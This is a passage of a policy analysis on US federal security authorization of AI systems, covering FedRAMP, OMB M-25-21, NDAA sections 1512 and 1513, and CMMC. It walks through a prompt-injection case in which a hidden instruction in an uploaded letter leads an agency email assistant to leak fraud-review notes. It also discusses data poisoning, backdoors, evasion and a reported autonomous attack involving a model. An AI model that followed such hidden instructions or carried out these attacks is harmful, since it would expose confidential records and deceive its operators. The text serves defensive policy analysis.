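The first row is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* tells agencies to send all API requests (requests from their own software) to a separate government address. If a programmer at the permit office used the ordinary address, the same model might answer, but the office would be outside the authorized service. For its command-line tool, OpenAI requires one exact version and a configuration file that the agency must not modify.

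The authorized version also has fewer features. In November the web version offered only chat, and its web search used OpenAI's stored copies of pages. A stored page can still contain a hidden instruction, but the search does not contact the live site, which probably removes one way for confidential text to reach an attacker. Perplexity's certified service includes live web search. Both services are Class C, so an official who compared only the class would miss this difference.

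The model can change while the certification stays in force. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in its FedRAMP environment in April 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the company had added the GPT-5.6 models by August, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack. The attack is a good reason to test a new model before giving it tools, though it is not evidence of a breach in the government service.

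Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, providers notify FedRAMP of significant changes instead of requesting approval. OpenAI does not offer older "legacy" models through its government API. The permit office could therefore spend two weeks testing a model and later have to replace it. The office's own permissions would still limit the damage a weaker successor could do.

### One hidden instruction from upload to reply

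Suppose the permit office uses OpenAI's government API to build its email assistant, which can open the fraud-review notes. An applicant uploads a letter with a hidden instruction to include the notes in the reply. The table shows how the instruction moves through the system.

| Step | Who controls it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant uploads the letter | The office | The office, in its upload rules and logs |
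| The office's software sends the letter to the model | Both | OpenAI for its service, the office for its software |
| The model follows the instruction or ignores it | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI for its own attack tests, the office for any it runs |
| The software opens the notes at the model's request | The office | The office, in the account's permissions |
| The software sends the reply | The office | The office, in its rules on who may receive what |

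Even if OpenAI protected its servers perfectly, it could not prevent the last two steps, because it has no record of who may read the notes and the request comes from a legitimate customer. A FedRAMP assessor has no reason to examine the office's software, because it is not part of OpenAI's service.

The third step is the easiest to overlook. The office's assessor may assume that FedRAMP has already dealt with the model, while the FedRAMP assessor may leave prompt injection to whoever builds the application. Both could reasonably report that the controls they assessed are in place, and the notes would still go to the applicant. The office's security plan should therefore specify who tests whether the model follows hidden instructions and what happens if it does.

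The division changes if a caseworker instead pastes the letter into the web version of ChatGPT. The model then has no connection to the notes or the mail system, so at worst it can mislead the caseworker or reveal other material in the conversation. But OpenAI now also controls how the answer is displayed, which is the step where EchoLeak let data out. An agency could test ChatGPT for a similar leak but would have to rely on OpenAI to fix it.

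### Reviews and public evidence in 2026

Much of this evidence comes from assessors whom the providers pay. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, calls this a conflict of interest, since the government relies on those assessors to verify the providers' claims. Her criticism strengthens the case for an agency to run some of its own tests, but it applies to cloud services generally and does not show that an assessor overlooked a flaw in ChatGPT or Gemini.

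DefenseScoop reported that after GenAI.mil's rollout, users and experts warned of possible data leaks and poisoned training data, and of an apparent lack of rigorous evaluation. These warnings were not audit findings.

The Pentagon's inspector general began a review on 29 June 2026 to follow up on earlier recommendations about AI (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). The announcement's title and list of recipients do not mention GenAI.mil, so it is unclear whether the review will cover the platform.

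FedRAMP's public listing for ChatGPT gives the type and class of certification but no results from poisoning, extraction or prompt-injection tests. OpenAI or its assessor may well have run such tests and included the results in the full package, which agencies have to request. An authorizing official with access to the package should check whether it includes results from adaptive attacks. If not, the agency can ask OpenAI for them or run its own tests through the government API, using invented records in place of the real fraud-review notes.

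## Whether a security authorization should cover accuracy and bias

A model can withstand every attack and still make bad decisions. People disagree about whether the authorizing official, who accepts a system's security risk, should also refuse to authorize a model for being inaccurate or unfair.

Résumé screening, one of the two workflows in NIST's predictive overlay, shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agency's model rejects candidates it rates as weaker before anyone reads their résumés, and the agency retrains it on interview results. For one job, 400 qualified people apply, and 100 of them have an employment gap of a year or more. The model passes 240 of the 300 without a gap (80 percent) but 40 of the 100 with one (40 percent).

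This could happen without an attack. If few of the agency's past hires had gaps, the model may have learned to treat a gap as a bad sign. Data poisoning could produce the same figures if a recruiter who wanted to keep such candidates out recorded their successful interviews as failures and the model learned from those records. Neither the rejected candidates nor a tester who saw only the model's decisions could tell which had happened.

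The authorizing official has a clear reason to refuse to authorize a poisoned model, because someone has corrupted its data. But an unfair model's access controls, logs and integrity checks may all work perfectly, in which case evidence about controls gives the official no reason to refuse.

### Answers from the Pentagon, MITRE and NIST

The Pentagon's 2025 guide gives the most direct answer. DoD wants performance to inform authorizing officials' decisions but does not make the officials responsible for it. The guide sets no performance expectations and refers programs to the Responsible AI Toolkit from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. Yet DoD also lists bias and drift with data poisoning among the threats to models in operation.

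On its own risk management page on ai.mil, that office asks programs to identify the authorizing official responsible for "granting authorization for deployment". The page's other questions are about cybersecurity, and none mentions accuracy or bias. A program that relied on this page alone could get permission to deploy the unfair model without anyone asking how well it chooses candidates.

Kressel and colleagues left fairness and reliability out of *SAFE-AI* as not directly related to security, but one of their 40 threats is "AI bias". Its causes include unrepresentative data and accidental correlations as well as attacks. They list six controls for it, which cover control assessments, baseline configuration, security plans, rules of behavior, developers' configuration management and the origin of data. Five of the six are in the moderate baseline. An agency could implement all six without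 measuring how many good candidates the model rejects.

NIST's draft overlay addresses performance in two security controls. In the discussion of CM-4, NIST warns that a minor configuration change could introduce bias or drift, or affect accuracy, and extends the analysis of changes to cover effects on the model's behavior. This would help if an update made the screener unfair, but not if the screener had been unfair from the start, because CM-4 applies only when something changes.

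SA-15(1), on quality metrics, fits that case better because it applies before deployment. The agency could require that pass rates for qualified candidates with and without gaps differ by no more than 10 percentage points, and the unfair model would fail. But NIST does not specify who in the organization should choose the metrics, and an agency that measured only overall accuracy could still deploy the model.

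### The civilian route for high-impact AI

Civilian agencies have a separate process for addressing harm from AI decisions, whether or not an attack caused it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, created this process. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI. It replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier OMB policy that had separate categories for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights.

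AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, employment, access to government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision. Unlike a FIPS 199 rating, this test depends on what the agency uses the output for.

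OMB requires seven practices for high-impact AI. The examples in the table show how an agency might apply them to the résumé screener.

| Required practice | Example for the résumé screener |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Compare its verdicts with those of experienced recruiters |
| Impact assessment | Document its purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check pass rates after every update |
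| Training for operators | Teach recruiters what the model can and cannot judge |
| Human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | Return to manual screening if the model fails |
| Human review and appeals, where appropriate | Let rejected candidates ask a person to look again |
| Feedback from users and the public, where appropriate | Let recruiters and applicants report problems |

The impact assessment resembles a security authorization. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the AI looks for gaps, and the person accepting the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. OMB does not require that person to be the authorizing official, so one official may accept the screener's security risk while another accepts the risk that it treats candidates unfairly.

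The testing practice would expose the unfair model even if the agency had bought it and could not see the training data. OMB tells agencies in that position to query the service and observe its answers, or to give the vendor test data and get the results. But OMB sets no passing score, so the official who signs could still accept the difference between 80 and 40 percent.

OMB's definition of a "significant modification" also offers some help with retraining. A modification is significant if it changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, so the agency could repeat its original test after each retraining and treat a large change in the results as significant.

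### Waivers, deadlines and hiring in 2026

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of the practices for a particular use by determining in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, unless law or policy prevents it. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency should still follow the practices where it can.

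Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices or stop using high-impact AI that did not comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and retired or rolled back four others. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished and the monitoring protocols as in development. The Department of Labor listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

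These inventories depend on agencies classifying their AI correctly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires a separate entry for each high-impact use, but an agency that misclassifies such a use as lower risk does not have to show compliance with the seven practices.

M-25-21, for example, presumes that pre-employment screening is a high-impact use of AI. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explained when that presumption no longer holds. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM generally does not consider AI support for evaluating applicants high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record before deciding. If the official only approves the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. An agency claiming the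 exception must give its Chief AI Officer documented reasons.

For the résumé screener, it matters whose record the official reviews. A recruiter may carefully read every résumé that the model passes and none that it rejects. In that case, the model alone has rejected the 60 qualified people with gaps. On OPM's reasoning the screener should be high-impact, but an agency could easily cite the recruiter's careful reading and conclude that it isn't. If it did, OPM would still require the agency to check veterans' preference and keep existing ways to reconsider adverse eligibility decisions, but there would be no independent review of the AI.

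The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found other gaps in OMB's AI guidance. Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, reports that the guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges. For example, it did not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit AI that processes sensitive information, which résumés often contain.

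### Testing and evaluation at the Pentagon

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, and its rules for high-impact AI do not apply to intelligence agencies. The memo could still cover a Pentagon personnel office's résumé screener if the screener were an ordinary administrative system. However, the Pentagon would not have to list the screener in a public inventory, because OMB exempts the department from that requirement.

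For its own AI, DoD relies on test and evaluation, its process for checking whether equipment works. Instruction 5000.89 sets the general requirements, and Directive 3000.09 adds rules for autonomous weapons. In the process DoD describes, the team scans and hardens a model, then tests whether its performance is within accepted limits. The cybersecurity team uses the results in its own assessment of the model, and the results then go into the authorization package.

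For the helicopter maintenance model, such a test could measure how many failing gearboxes the model misses and how many sound ones it flags. The unit would also need to know the test conditions, because a model that misses 2 percent of failures in a temperate climate may miss many more in a desert, where sand changes the vibrations. DoD requires rigorous testing focused on data but leaves the details to the instruction and other guidance, including manuals that were still forthcoming in July 2025. It also expected that the Chief Digital and AI Office and system owners would probably have to set the thresholds for acceptable performance.

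### The case for one decision

None of these bodies proposes combining the two approvals, but some of their statements support doing so. Kressel and colleagues note that accidental threats can have similar consequences to deliberate ones, and recommend that defenders address both. In the résumé screener example, a recruiter who lies about interviews to keep out candidates with gaps is poisoning the data, but one who sincerely but unfairly marks the same candidates down produces identical records, and the model learns the same thing. An official who could act only on poisoning would have to establish the recruiter's motive before acting.

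If a 40 percent pass rate is unacceptable, the official responsible for hiring can still switch off the screener before anyone knows the cause. The repair depends on the cause. Security staff would have to remove a malicious recruiter's access and find the false records, whereas an unfair model may need different training data or no automatic rejections at all.

Another reason to cover accuracy and bias is that integrity seems to include correct output. DoD warns that neglecting the integrity and confidentiality of AI systems and their data can lead to biased outputs. If an authorizing official must protect integrity, a model that gives wrong answers looks like the official's failure. But the federal statute on information security defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. The recruiter's false records arguably fall under that definition, but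 the unfair model's verdicts do not, because nobody altered anything improperly. NIST's attack taxonomy likewise treats wrong output as an integrity violation when it serves an attacker's aims.

A single decision would at least make it clear where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* reports that agencies and vendors can struggle with the layers of AI and procurement rules, especially in working out when to do risk and impact assessments. With two approvals, each official may also assume that the other has examined a problem, though an agency could avoid this by naming who is responsible for each test.

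### The case for separate decisions

The strongest reason for separate decisions is expertise. DoD makes cybersecurity teams responsible for protecting data and models, and project and system owners responsible for how their data is used. An authorizing official may know a lot about networks but very little about which candidates make good analysts. Specialists could advise the official, but whoever sets the acceptable error rate still has to make a hiring judgment, weighing the harm of rejecting a good candidate against the harm of interviewing a bad one.

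The current administration wants agencies to adopt AI faster. In a release from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that a Trump memo was pushing national security agencies to move faster on AI as well. If the authorizing official had to wait for a full fairness study, a finished security assessment could sit unused for months.

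This argument can also support a single decision, since two approvals mean two sets of paperwork. According to Engadget's *White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*, OMB wanted AI accountability to resemble the existing IT process "instead of creating new layers of approvals". Separate decisions save time only if the teams work in parallel and share their tests. Skipping the performance review would be faster still, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies risk failed projects and harm to the public without such measures.

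Separate decisions also make accountability clearer. If the authorizing official were responsible for everything, the head of hiring could defend the unfair model by citing its ATO. DoD's approach avoids this only if someone else is responsible for performance, and in July 2025 DoD had not yet decided who would set the thresholds.

### Robustness under attack and under ordinary change

Robustness, a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly, is not clearly either official's responsibility. For example, rewording a résumé without changing the candidate's qualifications should not change the screener's verdict.

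An evaluation team would ask how often ordinary changes break this rule. If they break it 1 percent of the time, a typical applicant has a 1 percent chance of getting a different verdict because of a harmless choice of words. A security tester would ask whether an attacker can find any change that works. If attempts were independent, an unqualified applicant who tried 100 wordings on an accurate copy of the model would have about a 63 percent chance of finding one that passed. Both figures come from the same weakness in the model, but the head of hiring might accept 1 percent, while 63 percent is unacceptable to the authorizing official.

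Ordinary changes can also look like an attack. If a popular job site started listing skills in a table that the screener reads badly, the pass rate might drop from 60 to 45 percent within a week. NIST's draft for SC-5(3) treats activity outside performance thresholds as a possible sign of an attack and calls for notifications and incident response. Security staff would investigate, find no intruder and perhaps close the incident, while the screener kept rejecting good candidates. They would need to pass the problem to the evaluation team. That team should likewise alert security staff if it found that only résumés with one odd phrase were passing.

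Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, so repairs can create a conflict. If the security team alone decided whether to use it, the agency might block a few dishonest applicants but reject many more honest ones. If the hiring office decided alone, it might keep the more accurate model without knowing how easily applicants could deceive it. Robustness is therefore a good reason to require both officials to share evidence and review the same version of the model. It does not show that one person should make both decisions, because the officials still have to weigh different harms.

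### Shared evidence and a separate threshold

A middle arrangement would put performance evidence in the authorization package but let another official set the threshold. For the résumé screener, it could work as follows:

1. Before testing, the head of hiring sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference in pass rates, and the Chief AI Officer reviews them.
2. A team that did not build the model tests it on ordinary résumés, while security testers attack the same version.
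3. Both sets of results go into the package, next to the thresholds.
4. The head of hiring decides whether the performance is acceptable. The authorizing official decides whether the security risk is acceptable, and asks security staff to explain any result that could be a sign of tampering.
5. The authorizing official makes the ATO conditional on the head of hiring's approval.

Under this arrangement, the head of hiring would stop the unfair model. Both officials would have grounds to stop the poisoned one, and the authorizing official would keep it off until security staff had dealt with the false records. With a condition in the ATO, the authorizing official would also not have to judge what counts as fair.

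The Pentagon already has much of this arrangement, since its test results enter the package and it expects others to set the thresholds. A civilian agency could set it up by adding the impact assessment from M-25-21 to the security package. It could do this when it updates its system authorization policies to align with the memo, as OMB has told agencies to do. For AI that is not high-impact, the agency itself would have to require the performance test.

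The main weakness is that the person who sets the threshold may also want the system to run. A head of hiring under pressure to fill jobs quickly could allow a difference of 40 percentage points, and the unfair model would pass. OMB's independent reviewer could object but could not overrule the person accepting the risk. The authorizing official could at least refuse any threshold set after the test results were known, and require the reviewer's objections to stay in the package.

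## Laws and orders requiring AI security in defense systems and contracts

Most of the AI security guidance available to a Pentagon program is advisory. But in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law enacted on 18 December 2025, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to write an AI security policy for the whole department (Section 1512). It also required a security framework for the department's AI contractors (Section 1513). Neither section specifies a control or a test, so their effect depends on what the Pentagon writes.

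### A policy for the department

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI laws, lists what the policy must address: security over a system's whole life, the use of industry frameworks, staff training, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

Congress listed the threats that the policy must address. The table compares them with the risks in section 1513, using the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

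| Attack | Section 1512 (department) | Section 1513 (contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Yes, as "model serialization attacks" | Not separately |
| Altered model | Yes | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Not by name | Yes, as a supply-chain risk |
| Prompt injection | Yes | No |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | No |
| Model extraction or theft | Yes | Theft only |
| Leaked data | Yes | Yes |
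| Evasion | No | No |

Evasion is the most surprising omission. Both lists are examples, so the Pentagon may add to them. But the stated purpose of the testing standards in section 1512 is to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which may not cover evasion because an evasive input leaves the model unaltered. The Pentagon could follow the lists exactly without addressing an enemy who disguises a vehicle from a vision system.

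The policy could correct a weakness in the Pentagon's 2025 tailoring guide, which lets programs decide which of its AI controls are feasible. If the policy made some of those controls mandatory, an assessor could record a deficiency when a program omitted one. However, section 1512 sets no minimum result, so the Pentagon could meet the requirement for testing standards by telling every program to test once a year, without specifying which attacks to try.

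### A framework for contractors

Section 1513 applies to any organization that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a contract or other agreement with the department. The technology it covers includes source code, model weights, training data, algorithms and the software used to evaluate a model. A cloud company that only stored the helicopter model's weights would therefore have to follow the resulting rules.

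The depot that repairs the gearboxes probably would not have to meet the requirements, even though it has a contract and its false reports could poison the model, because it repairs parts and does not develop or host AI. A subcontractor that labels the training data has no contract with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would have to make the main contractor pass the requirements on.

The framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend the department's existing security frameworks as far as feasible. It must also match the level of security to the risk. Contractors with the most capable AI systems would face the strictest level, similar to the protection required for a national security system. That level might suit a frontier model whose weights a foreign intelligence service would want to steal, but it would be excessive for most maintenance models.

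Section 1513 requires the Secretary to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's procurement rules, "or take other similar action" to make the framework binding. It imposes nothing on contractors directly, so suppliers have no contractual duty to follow it until the Pentagon changes its rules or contracts.

### Deadlines and deliveries

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. The table shows the main dates under the three sections.

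| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| AI security policy (1512) | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on AI security practices (1512) | 31 August 2026 |
| Update to Congress on the contractor framework (1513) | 16 June 2026 |
| The contractor framework itself (1513) | None |
| New procurement rules (1513) | None |
| Standard assessment framework (1533) | 1 June 2027 |
| Assessment of all major AI systems (1533) | 1 January 2028 |

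The first three dates had passed by December 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met them. The report and the update go to congressional committees, and the law does not require the Pentagon to publish them. In *The NDAA*, a July commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) list the June deadline for the update but do not report whether it arrived. The Pentagon was also supposed to establish a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April. They found no public material by the end of June showing that the committee existed, but they point out that the Pentagon had no duty to announce it.

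The policy matters more to programs because they would have to follow it. The guidance that NSA and its partners published in the spring covers several of the threats in section 1512 but would not satisfy the section by itself. A program should ask the department's chief information officer whether the policy exists before assuming that nothing newer than the 2025 guide applies.

Congress set no deadline for the contractor framework or the procurement rules, so neither can be overdue. This was a serious omission, because these are the parts that would change what a contractor has to do.

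Section 1533 sets dates but covers only "major" systems. Basumallik and colleagues explain that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems used solely for research or testing do not count. GenAI.mil has more than a million users and should qualify. The helicopter model would not qualify if 40 mechanics used it, even though its mistakes could cause a crash.

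### What contractors already have to do

Contractors must already protect any controlled unclassified information (CUI) they hold, such as technical data about a military helicopter. NIST SP 800-171 gives the requirements for doing so on systems outside the government. The Pentagon uses its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet them.

CMMC has three levels:

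- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements for less sensitive contract information, and contractors assess themselves.
- Level 2 has the 110 requirements in the second revision of SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, a company assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for programs that advanced attackers are likely to target, and the government does the assessment.

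The Pentagon began putting CMMC requirements into new contracts in November 2025, under a schedule that phases them in over three years.

NIST derived SP 800-171 largely from its moderate baseline, but left out controls that do not directly protect confidentiality, including SI-7, on integrity, and SI-10, on input validation. Leaving them out is sensible in a rule meant to stop contractors from leaking government documents, but it leaves a large gap for AI, because poisoning and evasion can do damage without leaking anything.

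In *CMMC for AI*, an article from the law firm Crowell & Moring, Ferraro calls section 1513 "an important first". The title fairly describes how the framework is supposed to work, but CMMC Level 2 applies to contractors that hold CUI, while section 1513 would cover those that work on the Pentagon's AI, even if their developers trained the model entirely on public data.

### A contractor trains the helicopter model

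Suppose the Army hires a company with 60 employees to build the helicopter maintenance model. It sends the company 30,000 repair records marked as CUI, and the contract requires CMMC Level 2.

The company must restrict access to the records, encrypt them where necessary, keep logs and train its staff. These duties apply to every system that stores or processes the records, including the server where the company trains the model. If it rents that server from a cloud provider, the provider must meet FedRAMP's moderate standard or an equivalent. If an intruder gets in, a standard DFARS clause requires the company to report the incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

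The company's duties are less clear once it has a trained model. SP 800-171 protects CUI but does not specify whether weights trained on CUI are themselves CUI. Kressel and colleagues' rule for models that learn from sensitive data implies that the weights should be treated as CUI. A company that disagreed could copy them to an ordinary laptop outside the assessed system, where a CMMC assessor would have no reason to look. The Army can prevent this by adding one sentence to the contract requiring the company to treat the weights as CUI.

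The table shows how far the existing duties would help against six attacks.

| Attack | Existing duties that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals the records or the weights | Access limits, encryption, logs, incident reports | The weights, if the company does not treat them as CUI |
| An employee alters the training records | Access limits and logs | No duty to hash the records and check for changes |
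| The depot sends false repair reports | None | Whether the reports are true |
| A downloaded base model contains a backdoor | Malware scans, if the backdoor is ordinary code | Behavior stored in the weights |
| A user extracts repair records from the model's answers | Limits on who may use the model | No test of what the model reveals |
| Someone manipulates a sensor to hide a failing part | None | How easily the model can be fooled |

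An assessor could therefore correctly give the company the maximum CMMC score of 110 points even if the model it delivers labels a failing gearbox healthy, because CMMC Level 2 is about keeping the Army's records confidential.

The Army still has to assess the model before using it, but by then the company may have merged the records into one large file and lost track of which came from the depot. A contract rule under section 1513 could require the company to keep track of each record's source, because the framework must cover risks such as data poisoning.

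### Presidential orders and Pentagon memos

The executive branch has also issued instructions on AI security. The newest are two White House memoranda from June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI, and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) covers the cybersecurity of national security systems. The table lists them with earlier documents.

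| Document | Main effect on AI security | Current force |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Led to a framework under which agencies had to assess and test high-impact AI used for national security | None since 5 June 2026, when NSPM-11 rescinded it |
| Executive Order 14306, June 2025 | Agencies including the Pentagon must handle AI vulnerabilities in their existing processes for tracking and fixing flaws | Binding on those agencies |
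| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommends better AI security frameworks and an assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Policy, with no binding force of its own |
| Pentagon AI strategy memo, January 2026 | Gives priority to fast adoption | Department policy, which cannot override a statute |
| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Orders a governance policy and baseline security practices for AI | Binding on agencies |
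| NSPM-12, 12 June 2026 | Makes NIST's standards a minimum for national security systems unless CNSS decides otherwise | Binding on agencies |

Executive Order 14306 works best for flaws that a supplier can assign a number to and fix, such as EchoLeak. A backdoor in the helicopter model would be harder to handle under the order, because it might exist in only one model and no patch would remove it. Agencies could still share the hash of a poisoned model file so that others could check for it.

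NSPM-11 replaced the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance before the new rules were ready. It gave CNSS and the Office of Management and Budget until 3 September to issue a policy on AI governance for national security systems. The policy is supposed to match M-25-21's rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. If they missed that deadline, these systems have had no such government-wide policy since June.

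The memorandum gave intelligence and defense officials, including NSA's director, until 3 October to develop baseline AI security practices and standard methods for testing AI. These could be its most useful results for an assessor, especially if the test methods include adaptive attacks. White House officials review both before publication, so the lack of a published document would not prove a missed deadline.

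Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. This is broadly right, since the memorandum tells agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". But it also requires rigorous security measures, including a contract term that could be stricter than anything in the 2025 guide: agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a mission-critical AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

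Such a term would go further than FedRAMP's rule, which only requires suppliers to give notice of significant changes. Under a contract that followed NSPM-11, the Pentagon could insist on testing a replacement model first. The term also conflicts with the aim of speed, because each approval takes time. Officials could avoid the delay by deciding that few changes are "material." Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's main policies will become contract requirements, and notes that agencies must end agreements with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with those policies.

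NSPM-12 rescinded the 2022 memorandum under which NSA's director issued binding directives for national security systems. The director may now issue emergency directives, and CNSS issues the others.

NSPM-12 also reverses the usual rule that NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems. This may make little difference to the choice of ordinary controls, because CNSS already adapts NIST's catalog in CNSSI 1253. If NIST finishes its AI overlays, however, programs could disagree about whether NSPM-12 makes them a minimum, because the overlays could be considered guidance rather than standards. CNSS would have to settle the matter. CNSS also had to review all its existing instructions by 10 September under the memorandum and finish revising or rescinding them within another 90 days, so CNSSI 1253 may change.

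The January memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is the clearest sign of how the Pentagon may use its discretion. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo does not waive section 1512 or 1513. But section 1513 requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Hegseth had already said he considers speed more important. Basumallik and colleagues conclude that Congress may have to press the Pentagon to weigh them rigorously.

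### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next NDAA could add to these duties, but it was not yet law at the end of November 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July. Senate Democrats had blocked debate a week earlier because of the war in Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Staff began reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's version in September. A vote was unlikely before December but enactment was still likely, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) noted that negotiations were continuing on 28 November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, lawmakers will have to start again.

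The House bill would set up a program for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Unlike the one-time report in section 1512, the program would give the Pentagon a continuing record of these problems. If one base found a backdoor in the helicopter model, the other bases could learn of it before relying on the same evidence.

A May draft of part of the bill, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, also includes a framework for the security, authorization, and rapid deployment of AI models on the department's shared platforms. The framework could save work if it gave every program the same test results for a model, but it could weaken authorization if officials tested less to meet the faster schedule. The framework is in section 1512 of the draft, and the AI security policy is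 in section 1512 of the 2026 law, so a reference to "section 1512" needs a year.

The Senate committee's bill would standardize the Risk Management Framework across the military services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. That could make it easier for the Navy to reuse the Army's assessment of a model, but it would not make the assessment better at detecting attacks unless the common rules also covered models. The bill also calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents.

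A procurement provision in the House bill could work against the 2026 law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a section that limits the use of certain contract clauses for commercial products. The Pentagon buys its main language models from commercial suppliers, so a broad limit could keep a future AI security clause out of the contracts for those models.

### Cost, duplicated rules and the case for binding ones

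Contractors have good reason to worry about another layer of rules, because a company that supplies a language model to the Pentagon may already need a FedRAMP certification, a Pentagon impact level and CMMC. Each requires its own evidence, even though many of the safeguards, such as access control and logging, are the same. Congress acknowledged this problem in the same law. MeriTalk reported that the compromise text required the defense secretary to harmonize cybersecurity rules for the defense industry by June 2026.

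The cost is also heaviest for small companies, because much of it is the same whatever the size of the contract. If an AI security assessment cost $150,000, it would take 7.5 percent of a $2 million contract but less than 0.1 percent of a $200 million one. The company building the helicopter model might decide not to bid, and the Army could have fewer suppliers and no better security. *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (Friedman, 2025) reported that an early version of the 2026 bill paired the AI framework with a study of how small businesses were coping with CMMC.

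Another objection is that attacks on AI change faster than procurement rules do, so a clause requiring a particular prompt-injection filter could soon be out of date.

Supporters of binding rules can point out that if an attack makes the helicopter model fail, the Army loses the helicopter, while the company that skipped the tests has already saved money. A careful competitor might have lost the contract because it included testing in its price. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues that procurement requirements give vendors an incentive to build security in from the start. Voluntary guidance is less effective at this because it lets less careful companies offer a lower price.

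The objection about duplication is convincing for ordinary safeguards but weak for attacks on models. A rule that made the helicopter contractor document its access controls a second time would add cost and little else. But neither CMMC nor SP 800-171 requires it to check its training data for poison or to test the model against evasion, so a rule on those points would duplicate nothing in them. The Pentagon could accept existing certifications for everything they already cover and add only a few duties for AI. For example, it could require contractors to:

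- protect weights as carefully as the data used to train them
- keep a record of where each batch of training data came from
- report which attacks testers tried on the model, how many attempts they made and how often they succeeded
- get approval before replacing a model that the department has tested

None of these depends on a particular defense, so they would become outdated more slowly than a required filter. They also do not require anything contractors cannot deliver, such as a language model that never follows a hidden instruction. The testing would still be expensive for a small company. The Pentagon could pay for it as a separate item in the contract, so that no company could win by leaving testing out of its price.
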